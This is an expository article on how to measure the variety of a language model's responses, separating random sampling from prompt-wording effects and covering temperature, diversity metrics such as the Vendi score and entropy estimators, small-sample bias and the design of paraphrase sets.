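# Separating random sampling from prompt wording when measuring how varied a language model's responses are

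## What one diversity figure mixes together

A large language model is a program that answers or continues a piece of text, called the prompt. When a user sends the same prompt twice, the two responses usually differ. They also differ when the user rewords the request, possibly for another reason. *Response spread* is how much a set of responses differ from one another under a stated measure. How much spread people want depends on the task. A novelist who asks for ten plots gains little from ten versions of one plot, while a clinic that summarises patient records with a model wants the same summary each time. Response spread is also central to a dispute about whether language models are making writing and thought more uniform. Studies in that dispute often report it as one number, which can mix the effect of random sampling with the effect of how someone worded the prompt.

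### A prompt fixes a distribution

As *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains, a trained model maps an input text to a probability distribution over output texts, and the same input always yields the same distribution (at least on an ideal computer) because the weights no longer change after training. The user reads one draw from that distribution.

The draw happens in small steps. At each step the model gives a score $z_v$, called a logit, to every token $v$ in its vocabulary, a token being a word or a fragment of one. The software turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token at random, appends it to the text and repeats. Two common settings alter the probabilities before the pick. The first is temperature, $T$, for which *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) gives the usual formula:

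$$P_T(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_{v'} \exp(z_{v'}/T)}$$

Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent at temperature $T=1$, the model's own distribution. At $T=0.5$ the probabilities become about 78, 20 and 2 percent, and at $T=2$ they flatten to about 47, 33 and 19 percent. As $T$ approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 100 percent, and the limit is called greedy decoding.

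The other setting is top-p, or nucleus sampling. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced it because sampling from the full vocabulary occasionally picks an absurd token from the long tail of unlikely ones. The software keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold $p$, then rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) defines this set formally. With $p=0.8$ in the example above, the 10 percent token drops out and the other two rise to 67 and 33 percent.

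Higher temperature tends to widen the spread of answers. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) had models choose travel destinations in six settings (three airports, each with two personas) at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0. Shannon entropy, which is high when answers are spread evenly over many options, rose with temperature in all six settings, and the number of different destinations rose in most. But temperature can only redistribute probability among answers that already have some, and occasionally one answer has nearly all of it. In *Beyond One Output* (2026), Reif, Yang and colleagues asked a model to name a Greek god or goddess. It returned Zeus at every temperature from 0.1 to 0.9, and only the phrasing around the name varied.

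An experimenter can't always choose these settings. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, states in its 2026 documentation that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature and top-p. A user's table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, lists most of OpenAI's reasoning models as accepting no sampling parameters, with an exception for GPT-5.2 when its reasoning effort is "none". For such models, an experimenter can measure the spread only under the settings the provider has chosen.

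A model's responses to the same prompt can still vary at temperature zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) describes an experiment in which 1,000 completions of "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature zero produced 80 distinct texts. All were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The differences come from small rounding errors, which depend on the order in which computers add long lists of numbers. That order depends on how many requests the server is processing together, and a tiny error can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. With software that fixed the order, all 1,000 completions were identical. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found similar divergence across types and numbers of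 graphics processors, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes it between prompts run alone and prompts run in a batch. This variation is usually small compared with that from ordinary sampling, but a study that treats temperature zero as noise-free will attribute it to something else.

### What one output hides

Most people see a model's responses one at a time. Reif and colleagues interviewed thirteen researchers who use language models for open-ended tasks and asked when it matters that a model produces a distribution and not a single answer. The participants said that one output gives a misleading impression of what a prompt does. Before one participant had programmatic access to a model, she recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts by hand hundreds of times in ChatGPT, because the rare behaviours she cared about didn't show up otherwise. Another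 complained that when he revises a prompt, "a single output from model A could have also come from model B".

The same difficulty arises with two wordings. If a model answers X 60 percent of the time and Y 40 percent of the time under both wordings, someone who tries each once will see two different answers 48 percent of the time, and may well conclude that the rewording had an effect. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* that sampling noise and prompt effects cannot be statistically distinguished with one sample per prompt, and that an analysis that omits the noise attributes it to the prompts or to the choice of model.

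The interviewees already separated random variation from the effects of prompt wording in their own work. They asked how varied the outputs were for a given input, and separately whether differences between prompts were meaningful "or just noise". They usually generated five to ten outputs and read them, but they had no agreed way to measure the variety. One asked whether stories with many different plots count as similar if every one is about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido. The researchers found the thirteen interviewees, ten of them PhD students, through one another's recommendations, so the interviews are poor evidence of how often users go wrong, but decent evidence that experienced users run into the problem and lack a tool for it.

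### Two models with the same pooled spread

A *question* is what the user is asking for, however it is phrased. A *wording* is one phrasing and format of a question, and a paraphrase is another wording of the same question. A *cell* is all the responses from one model to one wording under fixed sampling settings. The *within-prompt spread* is the spread among responses in one cell, which comes from random sampling alone. If different wordings shift the distribution of responses, they add further spread, called the *across-wording component*. The *pooled spread* is the spread of all the responses together, regardless of which wording or model produced them.

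Now take two imaginary models and the question of which city to visit for a weekend, in four wordings, with 100 responses to each. Model A picks Lisbon, Prague, Seville or Ghent at random, with equal chances, under every wording. Model B always answers Lisbon to the first wording, Prague to the second, Seville to the third and Ghent to the fourth. In both pools of 400 responses, each city makes up about a quarter. As a simple measure of spread, take the chance that two randomly drawn responses name different cities:

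| Two responses drawn from | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| the same wording | differ 3 times in 4 | never differ |
| two different wordings | differ 3 times in 4 | always differ |
| the whole pool | differ 3 times in 4 | differ 3 times in 4 |

The bottom row is the single diversity figure, which is the same for both. Any other measure computed only from the pool will also be the same for both, since the two pools contain the same answers in the same proportions.

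Yet the models behave differently. A user who dislikes Model A's suggestion can ask again, but a user of Model B will keep getting "Lisbon" until she rephrases the question. Raising the temperature won't make Model B's answers more varied, because the other three cities have zero probability under that wording. The developer has to vary the wording or retrain the model. To reduce variety, the developer would need to lower the temperature for Model A, but for Model B would need a fixed prompt template or training that makes its answers insensitive to phrasing. Model A has four acceptable answers and gives each the same probability, whereas Model B's answer depends on a feature of the prompt that has nothing to do with cities, which would be worrying if the question concerned a medical dose.

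Two common shortcuts in study design produce opposite errors here. If a study samples one wording many times, Model A will look diverse and Model B will look collapsed, because the study misses the other three cities that Model B gives under other wordings. If a study samples four wordings once each, it will find four different cities from Model B and, on average, 2.7 from Model A. Both models will then look sensitive to wording, although wording has no effect on Model A.

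Another shortcut is to compare wordings at temperature zero. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) queries each model at temperature zero under 30 variants of a prompt and uses the standard deviation of the numerical responses to measure prompt sensitivity. It measures variation across repeated samples separately, which is better than pooling the two sources into one figure. But greedy decoding keeps only the most likely option and discards its margin over the others. Suppose one wording gives Lisbon a probability of 51 percent and Prague 49, and another gives the reverse. The two distributions are nearly identical, but at temperature zero the first wording always produces Lisbon and the second always produces Prague. The across-wording component, as defined here, concerns the whole distribution, so estimating it requires several samples from each of several wordings.

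Real models fall somewhere between A and B, and where they fall affects the practical advice. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, a reanalysis of the best-known homogeneity result, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that if minority answers already appear under the default prompt, a different prompt can elicit them, but if they never appear, only changing the models could add them.

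### Scores, responses and error bars

Papers on this subject use "variance" for several different things, and a reader who doesn't notice will compare unrelated numbers.

One quantity reported as diversity is the variance of a score. Haase and colleagues asked twelve models for uses of a plastic bottle, collected 100 responses per model and prompt, and gave each response an average originality score between 1 and 5. They then divided the variance of that score (and, separately, of the number of ideas in a response) among models, prompts and repeated runs. This variance is worth studying, but it isn't the spread of the responses. Two lists of uses can both average 3.2 without sharing a single idea, so the score has no variance even though the responses differ entirely. Conversely, two solutions to an arithmetic problem may differ by only one digit, yet one gets full marks and the other zero.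 Score variance and response spread nearly coincide only when the response is itself a number, as when a model rates its agreement with a statement. Even then, researchers must decide how to handle refusals. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* leaves its sampling measure undefined when a model returns fewer than two valid responses, so that a model that refuses isn't counted as perfectly stable.

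Measuring how much the responses vary requires comparing the texts, or the ideas in them, with each other. This variation depends on the model, the prompt and the settings, and drawing more samples doesn't reduce it.

More samples reduce the uncertainty of the estimate without changing how varied the model's responses are. If Model A names Lisbon a quarter of the time, an estimate of that share has a standard error of 12.5 percentage points with 12 responses and 1.25 points with 1,200. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) adds that error from the particular items, prompt variants and repetitions in a study shrinks as the study includes more of them, but the effect of having chosen one model, temperature or scoring method does not shrink, no matter how long that one configuration runs. Similarly, even 10,000 responses to one wording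 don't show how the model will respond to another.

Confusing spread with uncertainty also makes small p-values look like large effects. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.857 between responses from the same model, against 0.657 for human responses to the same prompts, with $p < 10^{-88}$. The gap of 0.20 shows how much more similar the model responses are, while the p-value mostly reflects the amount of data. With enough responses, a gap of 0.02 could reach the same p-value.

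### What homogenisation studies claim

"Homogenisation" covers at least three claims, and evidence for one can leave the others open.

The narrowest claim is that a model repeats itself, which Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) call intra-model repetition in *Artificial Hivemind*. This claim is about how much a model's responses to the same prompt vary, so the right test is to sample the model repeatedly with that prompt.

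A broader claim is that different models give similar responses to the same prompt. This can be false even when each model repeats itself perfectly, as when one always says Lisbon and another always says Prague. In the multilingual study, responses from different models had an average similarity of 0.750, compared with 0.857 within a model, so switching models added more variety than resampling one. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found the same ordering with 18 models. It computed both quantities separately within each prompt, and the average distance between text embeddings (numerical representations of meaning) was 0.101 within a model and 0.176 between models. The between-model figure should be compared with the within-model figure because two exact copies of Model A would name different cities three times in four, which might look like disagreement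 between models if reported alone.

The claim with the largest social stakes is that many users end up with similar text. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) cites an experiment by Padmakumar and He in which writing with a feedback-tuned model reduced the diversity of content across authors. It also cites Kleinberg and Raghavan's argument that many decision-makers who rely on one algorithm can make worse decisions collectively, even if the algorithm is more accurate than each of them. The relevant quantity is the pooled spread across the wordings, drafts and models that real users bring, measured after they edit the text. Within-prompt spread can't replace this measurement. Model B has no within-prompt spread, but its users would get four cities between them if they phrased the question in four ways. If they all pressed the same button in a travel app, which sends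 the same prompt each time, they would all get Lisbon.

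## Choosing a spread measure and knowing its small-sample error

To test any of these claims, a researcher has to reduce a set of responses to a number that measures their spread. Several measures are common, and they can rank the same two models in opposite orders. Most also rise with the number of responses collected, even when the model stays the same, so comparing a small set with a large one can make wording appear to have an effect when it has none.

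### What the measures respond to

For example, a model asked which city to visit might give two sets of ten answers. In the even set, five answers are Lisbon and five are Prague. In the lopsided set, seven are Lisbon, and Prague, Seville and Ghent get one each.

The easiest measure is the *number of distinct answers*, which is 2 for the even set and 4 for the lopsided one. It ignores frequency, so a city that turns up once counts as much as one that turns up seven times.

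*Mean pairwise dissimilarity*, which ecologists call Rao's quadratic entropy, is the average distance between two responses. For $n$ responses $y_1, \dots, y_n$ and a distance $d$, Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, Many Modes*, compute it as

$$D = \frac{1}{\binom{n}{2}} \sum_{i<j} d(y_i, y_j)$$

For text, $d$ is usually one minus the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For city names, $d$ can be 0 for the same city and 1 for different cities, and $D$ is then the share of pairs with different cities. The even set has 25 such pairs out of 45, so its $D$ is 0.56, and the lopsided set has 24, so its $D$ is 0.53. The even set is slightly more varied by this measure, although it contains half as many cities.

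*Entropy* lies between the two. If answer $i$ has share $p_i$, the entropy is $H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, and $e^H$ is the *effective number*, the number of equally common answers that would give the same entropy. The effective number is 2.0 for the even set and 2.6 for the lopsided set. Rare answers raise it, but by less than they raise the plain count.

An effective number near two can describe one dominant answer and many rare ones, not just two roughly equally common answers. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each response to "Write a metaphor about time" compared time to. The 617 responses that gave a single metaphor had an effective number of 1.86, but 85 percent of them compared time to a river, and the rest were spread across many less common comparisons. The share of the most common answer should appear next to the effective number.

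Counting answers requires someone to decide which responses are the same answer, and long texts are often partly alike. The *Vendi score*, which Friedman and Dieng (2023), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed, extends the effective number to partial similarity. The researcher fills an $n \times n$ table $K$ with the similarity of every response to every other (with 1s on the diagonal), divides it by $n$ and finds its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. Each eigenvalue is roughly the share of the set that lies along one independent direction. For suitable similarity functions, including cosine, the eigenvalues are never negative and sum to 1, so they can take the place of the shares in the entropy formula:

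$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big)$$

If two responses have similarity 0.8, their normalized similarity matrix has eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.1, which give a Vendi score of 1.38. The score would be 1 if the responses were identical and 2 if they were completely dissimilar. When every pair of responses is either identical or completely dissimilar, the Vendi score equals the ordinary effective number.

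The Vendi score and mean pairwise dissimilarity diverge in two situations, which Friedman and Dieng illustrate with coloured shapes. The first is when variety is already high. If a model goes from ten equally common, wholly different answers to twenty, the Vendi score doubles, but mean pairwise dissimilarity rises only from 0.90 to 0.95. The second is when features vary together. Suppose each story has a thief or a nun as its hero and is set on a ship or in a desert. Two stories have a similarity of 1 if they share both features, 0.5 if they share one and 0 if they share neither. Mean pairwise dissimilarity is 0.67 both for a model that writes each of the four combinations once and for a model that writes the thief on the ship twice and the nun in the desert twice. The Vendi score is 2.8 for the first model and 2.0 for the second.

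*Effective rank* is the exponential of the entropy of a matrix's singular values, scaled to sum to 1. It comes from signal processing, and Friedman and Dieng point out that the Vendi score is the effective rank of the similarity table. The two measures differ if the analyst subtracts the average embedding first. Effective rank then counts the directions in which responses scatter around their average, regardless of how far they scatter. For 50 responses in which every pair has a cosine similarity of 0.805, the Vendi score is 3.4, while the effective rank after subtracting the average is 49, the highest possible value. If the similarity rises to 0.99, so that the responses are nearly identical, the Vendi score falls to 1.1, but the effective rank stays at 49.

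This happens with real data too. Among twelve metaphor topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, "time" was the least varied by within-model pairwise dissimilarity, but one of the two most varied by effective rank and by participation ratio, another count of directions. The responses lay close to the river metaphor, and the small differences between them pointed in many directions. Schaeffer and colleagues ranked the topics by pairwise dissimilarity because they were testing a claim about concentration. That choice seems right for homogenisation generally, because a reader who gets fifty slightly different river metaphors will still find them repetitive, however many directions they differ in.

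### Larger samples look more varied

Suppose a model has 20 equally likely answers to a question, and rewording the question doesn't change their probabilities. A single response has a 95 percent chance of missing any particular answer, so $n$ responses contain $20(1 - 0.95^n)$ distinct answers on average. The table compares this count with other measures of the same model.

| Average result from | 5 responses | 10 responses | 50 responses | True value |
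|---|---|---|---|---|
| distinct answers | 4.5 | 8.0 | 18.5 | 20 |
| effective number, from average entropy | 4.4 | 7.5 | 16.2 | 20 |
| pairwise disagreement, self-pairs included | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| pairwise disagreement, separate responses only | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Suppose a researcher collects 5 responses to each of 10 wordings and finds 4.5 distinct answers for a typical wording and 18.5 in the pool of 50. She would be wrong to conclude that rewording the question quadruples the variety, because 50 responses to a single wording would also have given 18.5 distinct answers.

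Counts and entropies are too low on average in small samples because they are plug-in estimates, which treat the observed frequencies as the true ones and so give a frequency of zero to any answer that hasn't appeared yet. The average over pairs of separate responses doesn't have this bias, since every pair is a fair draw of two responses from the model, and more pairs only make the average more precise. An estimate from five responses will still be noisy, but it won't be too low on average.

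That advantage disappears if the average includes self-pairs. This can easily happen by accident when a researcher averages the whole similarity table, including the diagonal, where each response is compared with itself and the distance is zero. Including self-pairs multiplies the result by $(n-1)/n$. If the mean cosine over separate pairs is 0.805, the dissimilarity is 0.195. With self-pairs it becomes $0.195 \times 49/50 = 0.191$ for 50 responses, a trivial error, but 0.156 for 5. Multiplying by $n/(n-1)$ corrects this error, but it doesn't remove the across-wording component's own small-sample bias. Identical texts from separate draws should still count as separate responses, because those repeats are part of what the study is measuring. Chen and colleagues keep these duplicates and exclude only self-pairs.

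The Vendi score also rises with sample size. In the earlier example, where every pair has a similarity of 0.805, it is 1.9 for 5 responses, 2.3 for 10 and 3.4 for 50. Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov (2026) prove in *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* that, for any data, the expected logarithm of the Vendi score never falls as the sample grows. They also found that the score, calculated with a Gaussian similarity function on three large image collections, was still rising at 20,000 images, about the largest number for which the exact calculation is practical.

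The Vendi score converges faster with cosine similarity. Ospanov and Farnia (2024), in *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?*, show that a number of samples on the order of the embedding's dimension is enough. With 768-dimensional image embeddings, the score had almost settled by 5,000 samples. Text embeddings also have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but a study of repeated sampling typically has only 10 to 100 responses per cell, too few for this guarantee to apply. The score may settle sooner when the responses are very similar, but confirming this requires plotting the score against the sample size.

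Ospanov and Farnia offer two alternatives. One is a truncated Vendi score, which keeps the $t$ largest eigenvalues, spreads the remainder evenly over them and converges with a number of samples on the order of $t$. It measures something slightly different from the full Vendi score. The other is the RKE score, which is one divided by the average squared similarity over all pairs. Its error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for every similarity function, so the error is small with thousands of images but can still be large with a handful of responses. The average includes each response paired with itself, so in the 20-answer example RKE would be about 4 with five responses.

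### Equal samples, corrections and unseen answers

The safest remedy is to compare sets of equal size. The researcher with ten wordings could draw 5 responses at random from her pool of 50, count the distinct answers, repeat this many times and average. She would get about 4.5, and the wording effect would vanish. Ecologists call this rarefaction, and for the distinct count a formula replaces the repeated draws. If $n_i$ of $n$ responses give answer $i$, a random subset of $m$ responses contains on average

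$$\sum_i \left[1 - \binom{n-n_i}{m} \Big/ \binom{n}{m}\right]$$

distinct answers. For $m = 5$, the lopsided set of cities gives 2.5 and the even set 1.99, compared with 4 and 2 at full size. The gap narrows because a city that appears once in ten responses drops out of half the subsets. A rarefied count thus describes the variety in five responses, which may be what a user who asks five times cares about, but it does not describe the model's full range. The subset size has to appear with the result.

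Rarefaction also works for entropy, though not perfectly. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) applied it to the vocabulary of text written by groups of model-driven agents, using the same number of tokens for each comparison. This greatly weakened the link between entropy and the amount of text but did not remove it, and the form of the remaining link depended on the number of tokens chosen.

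Another approach is to estimate the shortfall and add it back. With $r$ possible answers and a large sample of $n$ responses, plug-in entropy is too low by about $(r-1)/2n$. Farnia and colleagues trace this result to work from the 1950s. For 20 answers and 50 responses, the formula gives 0.19, close to the actual shortfall of 0.21. But it requires $r$, which nobody knows for an open-ended question.

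Unseen-answer estimators avoid this problem by using the answers that appeared exactly once. If many did, there are probably others that haven't appeared at all. The Good–Turing estimate of the *missing mass*, the total probability of all unseen answers, is $f_1/n$, where $f_1$ is the number of answers seen once and $n$ is the number of responses sampled. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) gives an example of 15 language-model responses with six meanings, which occur 8, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 times. The Good–Turing estimate is 3/15, or 20 percent. The true missing mass is 21 percent, spread over 21 unseen meanings with a probability of 1 percent each.

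Estimating the number of unseen meanings is much harder. The widely used Chao1 estimator adds $f_1^2/2f_2$ to the number of answers seen, where $f_2$ is the number seen exactly twice. In this example it gives about 8 meanings in total, while the true number is 27. Chao1 estimates a lower bound, as *Determining Window Sizes using Species Estimation for Accurate Process Mining over Streams* (2025) explains, so a result below the true number is not in itself a failure. *The Rest is Silence* (2025), which applies the method to music, explains that an estimated coverage of 0.5 means the sample contains at most half of the kinds that exist. Such an estimate may therefore justify saying that the model has at least eight answers to a question, but never that it has exactly eight.

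The estimated coverage $\hat{C} = 1 - f_1/n$ can also correct the entropy. The Chao–Shen estimator shrinks every observed share $\hat{p}_i$ to make room for the unseen answers, then gives extra weight to the rare ones, because each stands in for others like it that the sample missed:

$$\hat{H}_{CS} = -\sum_i \frac{\hat{C}\hat{p}_i \ln(\hat{C}\hat{p}_i)}{1 - (1 - \hat{C}\hat{p}_i)^n}$$

For the 15 responses, the plug-in estimate of the effective number is 4.1 and the Chao–Shen estimate is 6.0. If the six observed meanings share their 79 percent of the probability in the proportions observed, the true effective number is 9.7. In that case, the Chao–Shen correction removes about a third of the plug-in estimate's shortfall.

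Work on semantic entropy, a method for spotting unreliable answers, provides direct evidence on this. The method samples several responses to a factual question, usually about ten, groups those that imply one another, and computes the entropy of the groups. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, compared such estimates with a reference value computed from 100 responses and the model's own probabilities. On average, the plug-in estimate was too low at the usual sample sizes. Across four open models and four sets of questions, its mean squared error with ten responses ranged from 0.42 to 2.06, compared with 0.30 to 1.57 for Chao–Shen. The paper's hybrid estimator, which also uses how strongly the responses imply one another, did best, with errors between 0.27 and 0.82. The reference value is itself an estimate, so the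 true shortfall may be larger.

McCabe and Huang (2026), in *SENECA*, note that no entropy estimator is unbiased for every distribution. In their simulations, with ten draws from each of 72 distributions, the estimators with the least bias tended to have the most variance when there were more possible answers than draws. Chao–Shen had low bias but high variance, while plug-in entropy was stable but too low. Their own method, SENECA, looks for a value of the missing mass that, if assumed true, makes the formula for the expected missing mass return that same value. It had the lowest average error whenever possible answers outnumbered draws.

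In open-ended writing, every response in a sample is often different. Then $f_1 = n$, the Good–Turing estimate of coverage is zero, and the Chao–Shen formula is undefined. The sample shows only that there are many answers. A researcher can then collect more responses, group them more coarsely, or switch to mean pairwise dissimilarity, which doesn't require any answer to repeat.

Pairwise dissimilarity over separate responses is the best default for separating sampling from wording. It needs no correction for sample size and works both within one wording and between two. It hardly registers rare answers, so it is useful to also count the distinct answers in a fixed number of responses. With equal samples, an uncorrected count usually understates the difference between a varied cell and a repetitive one because it misses more of the varied cell's answers, but this error is more tolerable than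 showing a difference that doesn't exist.

### Response length

Two sets with the same number of responses can contain different amounts of text. As a text gets longer, fewer of its words are new, so it looks more repetitive. Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024), in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, measured this effect in six models' summaries of 500 news articles. They found a correlation of 0.87 between the total number of words and the compression ratio, which is the size of the text divided by its size after compression with a program such as gzip. A high ratio means the text is repetitive. For average pairwise similarity, the correlation with the number of words was 0.88 using ROUGE-L, which measures long shared sequences of words, 0.58 using BERTScore, which compares embeddings of the words, and 0.24 using BLEU, which counts short shared phrases.

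When Shaib and colleagues cut all texts to the length of the shortest, some rankings reversed. On the XSUM news collection, full-length articles had a higher compression ratio than their human-written summaries (2.51 against 2.28), so they seemed more repetitive. After truncation, the articles had the lower ratio (2.16 against 2.23). Among the models, StableLM wrote the longest summaries and looked the most repetitive before truncation. Afterward, FlanT5, whose summaries averaged 21 words, looked the most repetitive.

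These were responses to different articles, but the same problem can arise between wordings. If "Suggest a city" gets one line and "Could you help me pick a city?" gets three paragraphs, a difference in measured spread may come from length alone. A researcher can check this by truncating responses to the same length, although that removes the endings, where stories may differ most. A researcher can also report the average response length in each cell. Length doesn't explain every finding, however. Padmakumar and He found that writing with a feedback-tuned model reduced diversity, and Shaib and colleagues confirmed that this loss was independent of length.

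Very short and very long responses cause other problems. Chen and colleagues score a response by the fraction of its text that falls outside any sequence of 5 to 12 tokens it shares with other responses. A response of fewer than five tokens contains no such sequence, so fifty copies of "Lisbon" would all count as completely unique. Most of their responses were longer than 100 tokens, so this rarely affected them. One of the embedding models they tested processes only the first 384 tokens of a text, so it would give the same embedding to two stories that diverge only after that point.

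### Agreement with human judgments

An unbiased estimate is of little use if the measure ignores differences that people notice. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) cites Tevet and Berant (2021) as evidence that existing diversity metrics often correlate poorly with human judgments of how varied the content is. Zhang and colleagues also tried BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore, and the scores diverged from their own judgments of whether two responses were equivalent.

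They therefore built a classifier for that judgment. Two responses count as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names therefore count as the same answer. Stories with different plots about Joe and Fido, the case that puzzled one of Reif and colleagues' interviewees, would presumably count as different. To build the classifier, they labelled 1,100 pairs of responses themselves, trained a language model on 1,000 and tested it on the other 100. It agreed with the human label 79 percent of the time, but because the test was so small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70 to 86 percent.

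To count distinct answers, the software takes the responses in order and compares each with a randomly chosen member of every existing group. The response joins the first group whose member the classifier accepts as a match, or starts a new group if there is none. The average count ranged from 1.8 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 6.7 for Llama-3.2-1B, both released in 2024, on the full benchmark of 1,100 prompts with ten responses to each at temperature 1. Larger models usually had lower counts than smaller ones from the same family.

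The classifier's mistakes accumulate in this procedure. Suppose it wrongly merges two different responses one time in five, independently each time. The tenth response may be compared with as many as nine groups, and each comparison is another chance of a wrong merge. On average, the software would count ten different responses as about 5.5 answers. The published accuracy doesn't separate wrong merges from wrong splits, so the size of this effect in NoveltyBench is unknown. Rankings of models are probably more reliable than the counts. A study that compares wordings would benefit from hand-labelling a few hundred of its own response pairs.

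Chen and colleagues compared automatic measures at a larger scale, using 58,090 responses from three models to four sets of prompts. They defined *novelty* as how far a response lies from ten ordinary responses by the same model to the same prompt. They scored it in three ways, using embeddings, shared word sequences and a language model as judge. The rank correlations between the three scores were 0.66 to 0.80 over all responses, but only 0.32 to 0.38 among the ten responses that one method gave to one prompt. The scores therefore agree fairly well on which prompts elicit novel responses, but poorly on which responses to a given prompt are novel. A high correlation over a mixed set of prompts thus only weakly supports using a measure inside a single cell.

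The results for spread itself were less discouraging. Chen and colleagues scored sets of ten responses for diversity and compared the sets that five sampling methods produced for the same prompt. In this comparison, different diversity scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61, about as strongly as across all sets together (0.39 to 0.65). Each score gave almost the same results on two random halves of the prompts, so measurement noise can't account for the disagreement. The scores evidently capture different things, so a finding about wording is more convincing if it holds for more than one of them. The choice of embedding model made less difference. Across the 60 combinations of language model, prompt set and sampling method, diversity scores from three embedding models correlated at 0.87 to 0.98.

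Asking a language model to judge diversity does not settle the question either. Chen and colleagues gave the same 95 sets of responses to five judge models, whose agreement on diversity was 0.39 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, compared with 0.65 for novelty. Gemini 3 Flash, the judge they used for their main results, rated diversity between 0.6 and 1.2 points higher than the other four did on a five-point scale. The comparison included no human raters, and Chen and colleagues note that judges can agree with each other and still be wrong.

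## Choosing the prompts: how wording and format change measured spread

Papers use "rephrasing" for anything from swapping one preposition to telling the model that it is a poet with startling imagery. The measured effects on spread range from almost nothing to a severalfold increase, partly because some of these changes only reword the question, while others alter the text around it or ask for something else.

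### Three kinds of prompt change

Suppose the starting prompt is "Write a metaphor about time." A *paraphrase*, such as "Please give me a metaphor for time", is the same request in different words. A *format change* keeps the request but alters the text around it, for example by adding a chat model's markers for the start and end of the user's turn. A *request for originality*, such as "Write an original metaphor about time that avoids clichés", changes what counts as a good answer.

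To tell whether two prompts ask for the same thing, researchers can check whether one response would satisfy both equally well. "Time is a river" is a fair answer to a plain request for a metaphor about time, but a poor answer to a request that also rules out clichés. A model that gives this metaphor for the first prompt and a less common one for the second has followed an instruction. A study that counts this difference as sensitivity to wording will give its best robustness scores to models that ignore what users ask for. Only paraphrases measure sensitivity to wording. Format changes measure sensitivity to the interface, and requests for originality measure how far a model widens its range when asked.

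The statistical model in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* treats the wordings in a study as random draws from all those that someone might have used. This makes sense only if they all measure the same thing, so interchangeable wordings must share the task (or grading rubric), any content inserted into the prompt, the answer format, the level of reasoning and the method of scoring. Switching to step-by-step reasoning can change both how software reads the answer and what the question measures, so it belongs in the design as a separate factor.

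These conditions rule out several prompts that look like harmless variants of "Which city should I visit for a weekend?":

| Variant | What changes |
|---|---|
| "Can you suggest a city for a weekend trip?" | only the words |
| "Where should I go for a weekend?" | the task: villages and islands now count |
| "Which city should I visit this weekend?" | the task: the season and short notice now matter |
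| "Which city should I visit for a weekend? Reply with the name only." | the answer format |
| "Compare several options step by step, then pick a city for a weekend." | the level of reasoning |
| "Suggest a surprising city for a weekend." | the task: obvious answers no longer fit |

A single faulty prompt can make models look much more sensitive to phrasing than they are. The paper's example uses MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, with three models and five versions of the instructions. One version left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many of the responses to it were cut off at the length limit. Across the other four versions, accuracy ranged only from 83.9 to 85.3 percent, and prompt wording accounted for 2.7 percent of the variance of the estimated accuracy. Including the fifth version, with its cut-off responses scored as wrong, would have raised that share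 to 70 percent.

The paper applies its own conditions loosely when it counts different agent harnesses as prompt variants. A harness is the software that gives a model its system prompt and tools and runs it in a loop. Including harnesses makes sense when looking for every source of error in a benchmark score, but a study of wording should keep the harness fixed, because a model with a search tool isn't doing the same task as a model without one.

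### Wider answers and different answers

Changing the prompt can change how varied the responses in a cell are, or it can change which responses the model gives. Suppose a model answers one wording of the city question with Lisbon or Prague, half the time each, and another wording with Seville or Ghent, half the time each. Two responses to the same wording differ half the time, so comparing the two cells' spreads shows no effect. But the two wordings share no answers, and two responses drawn from the whole pool differ three times in four.

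The across-wording component arises when a change in wording replaces some answers with others. Measuring it requires comparing responses to one wording with responses to another. Nearly all the experiments described below instead compute the spread for each prompt separately and then compare those spreads, which can show that a prompt widens the range of responses but not that it shifts them.

### Writing, screening and recording a paraphrase set

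It helps to first write down the question and everything that must stay constant, such as the expected length and format of the answer. Several people can then write wordings independently, since one author tends to reuse the same sentence patterns. A language model can generate more wordings, but it also tends to reuse phrasings, and the researcher should save the prompt used to generate them.

Someone who hasn't seen any responses should then check each wording against the conditions. If a researcher looks at the responses first and drops the wordings that produced unusual ones, she removes the effect she is trying to measure. In the MMLU example, the missing instruction would have justified excluding the fifth version before anyone ran it, whatever its accuracy.

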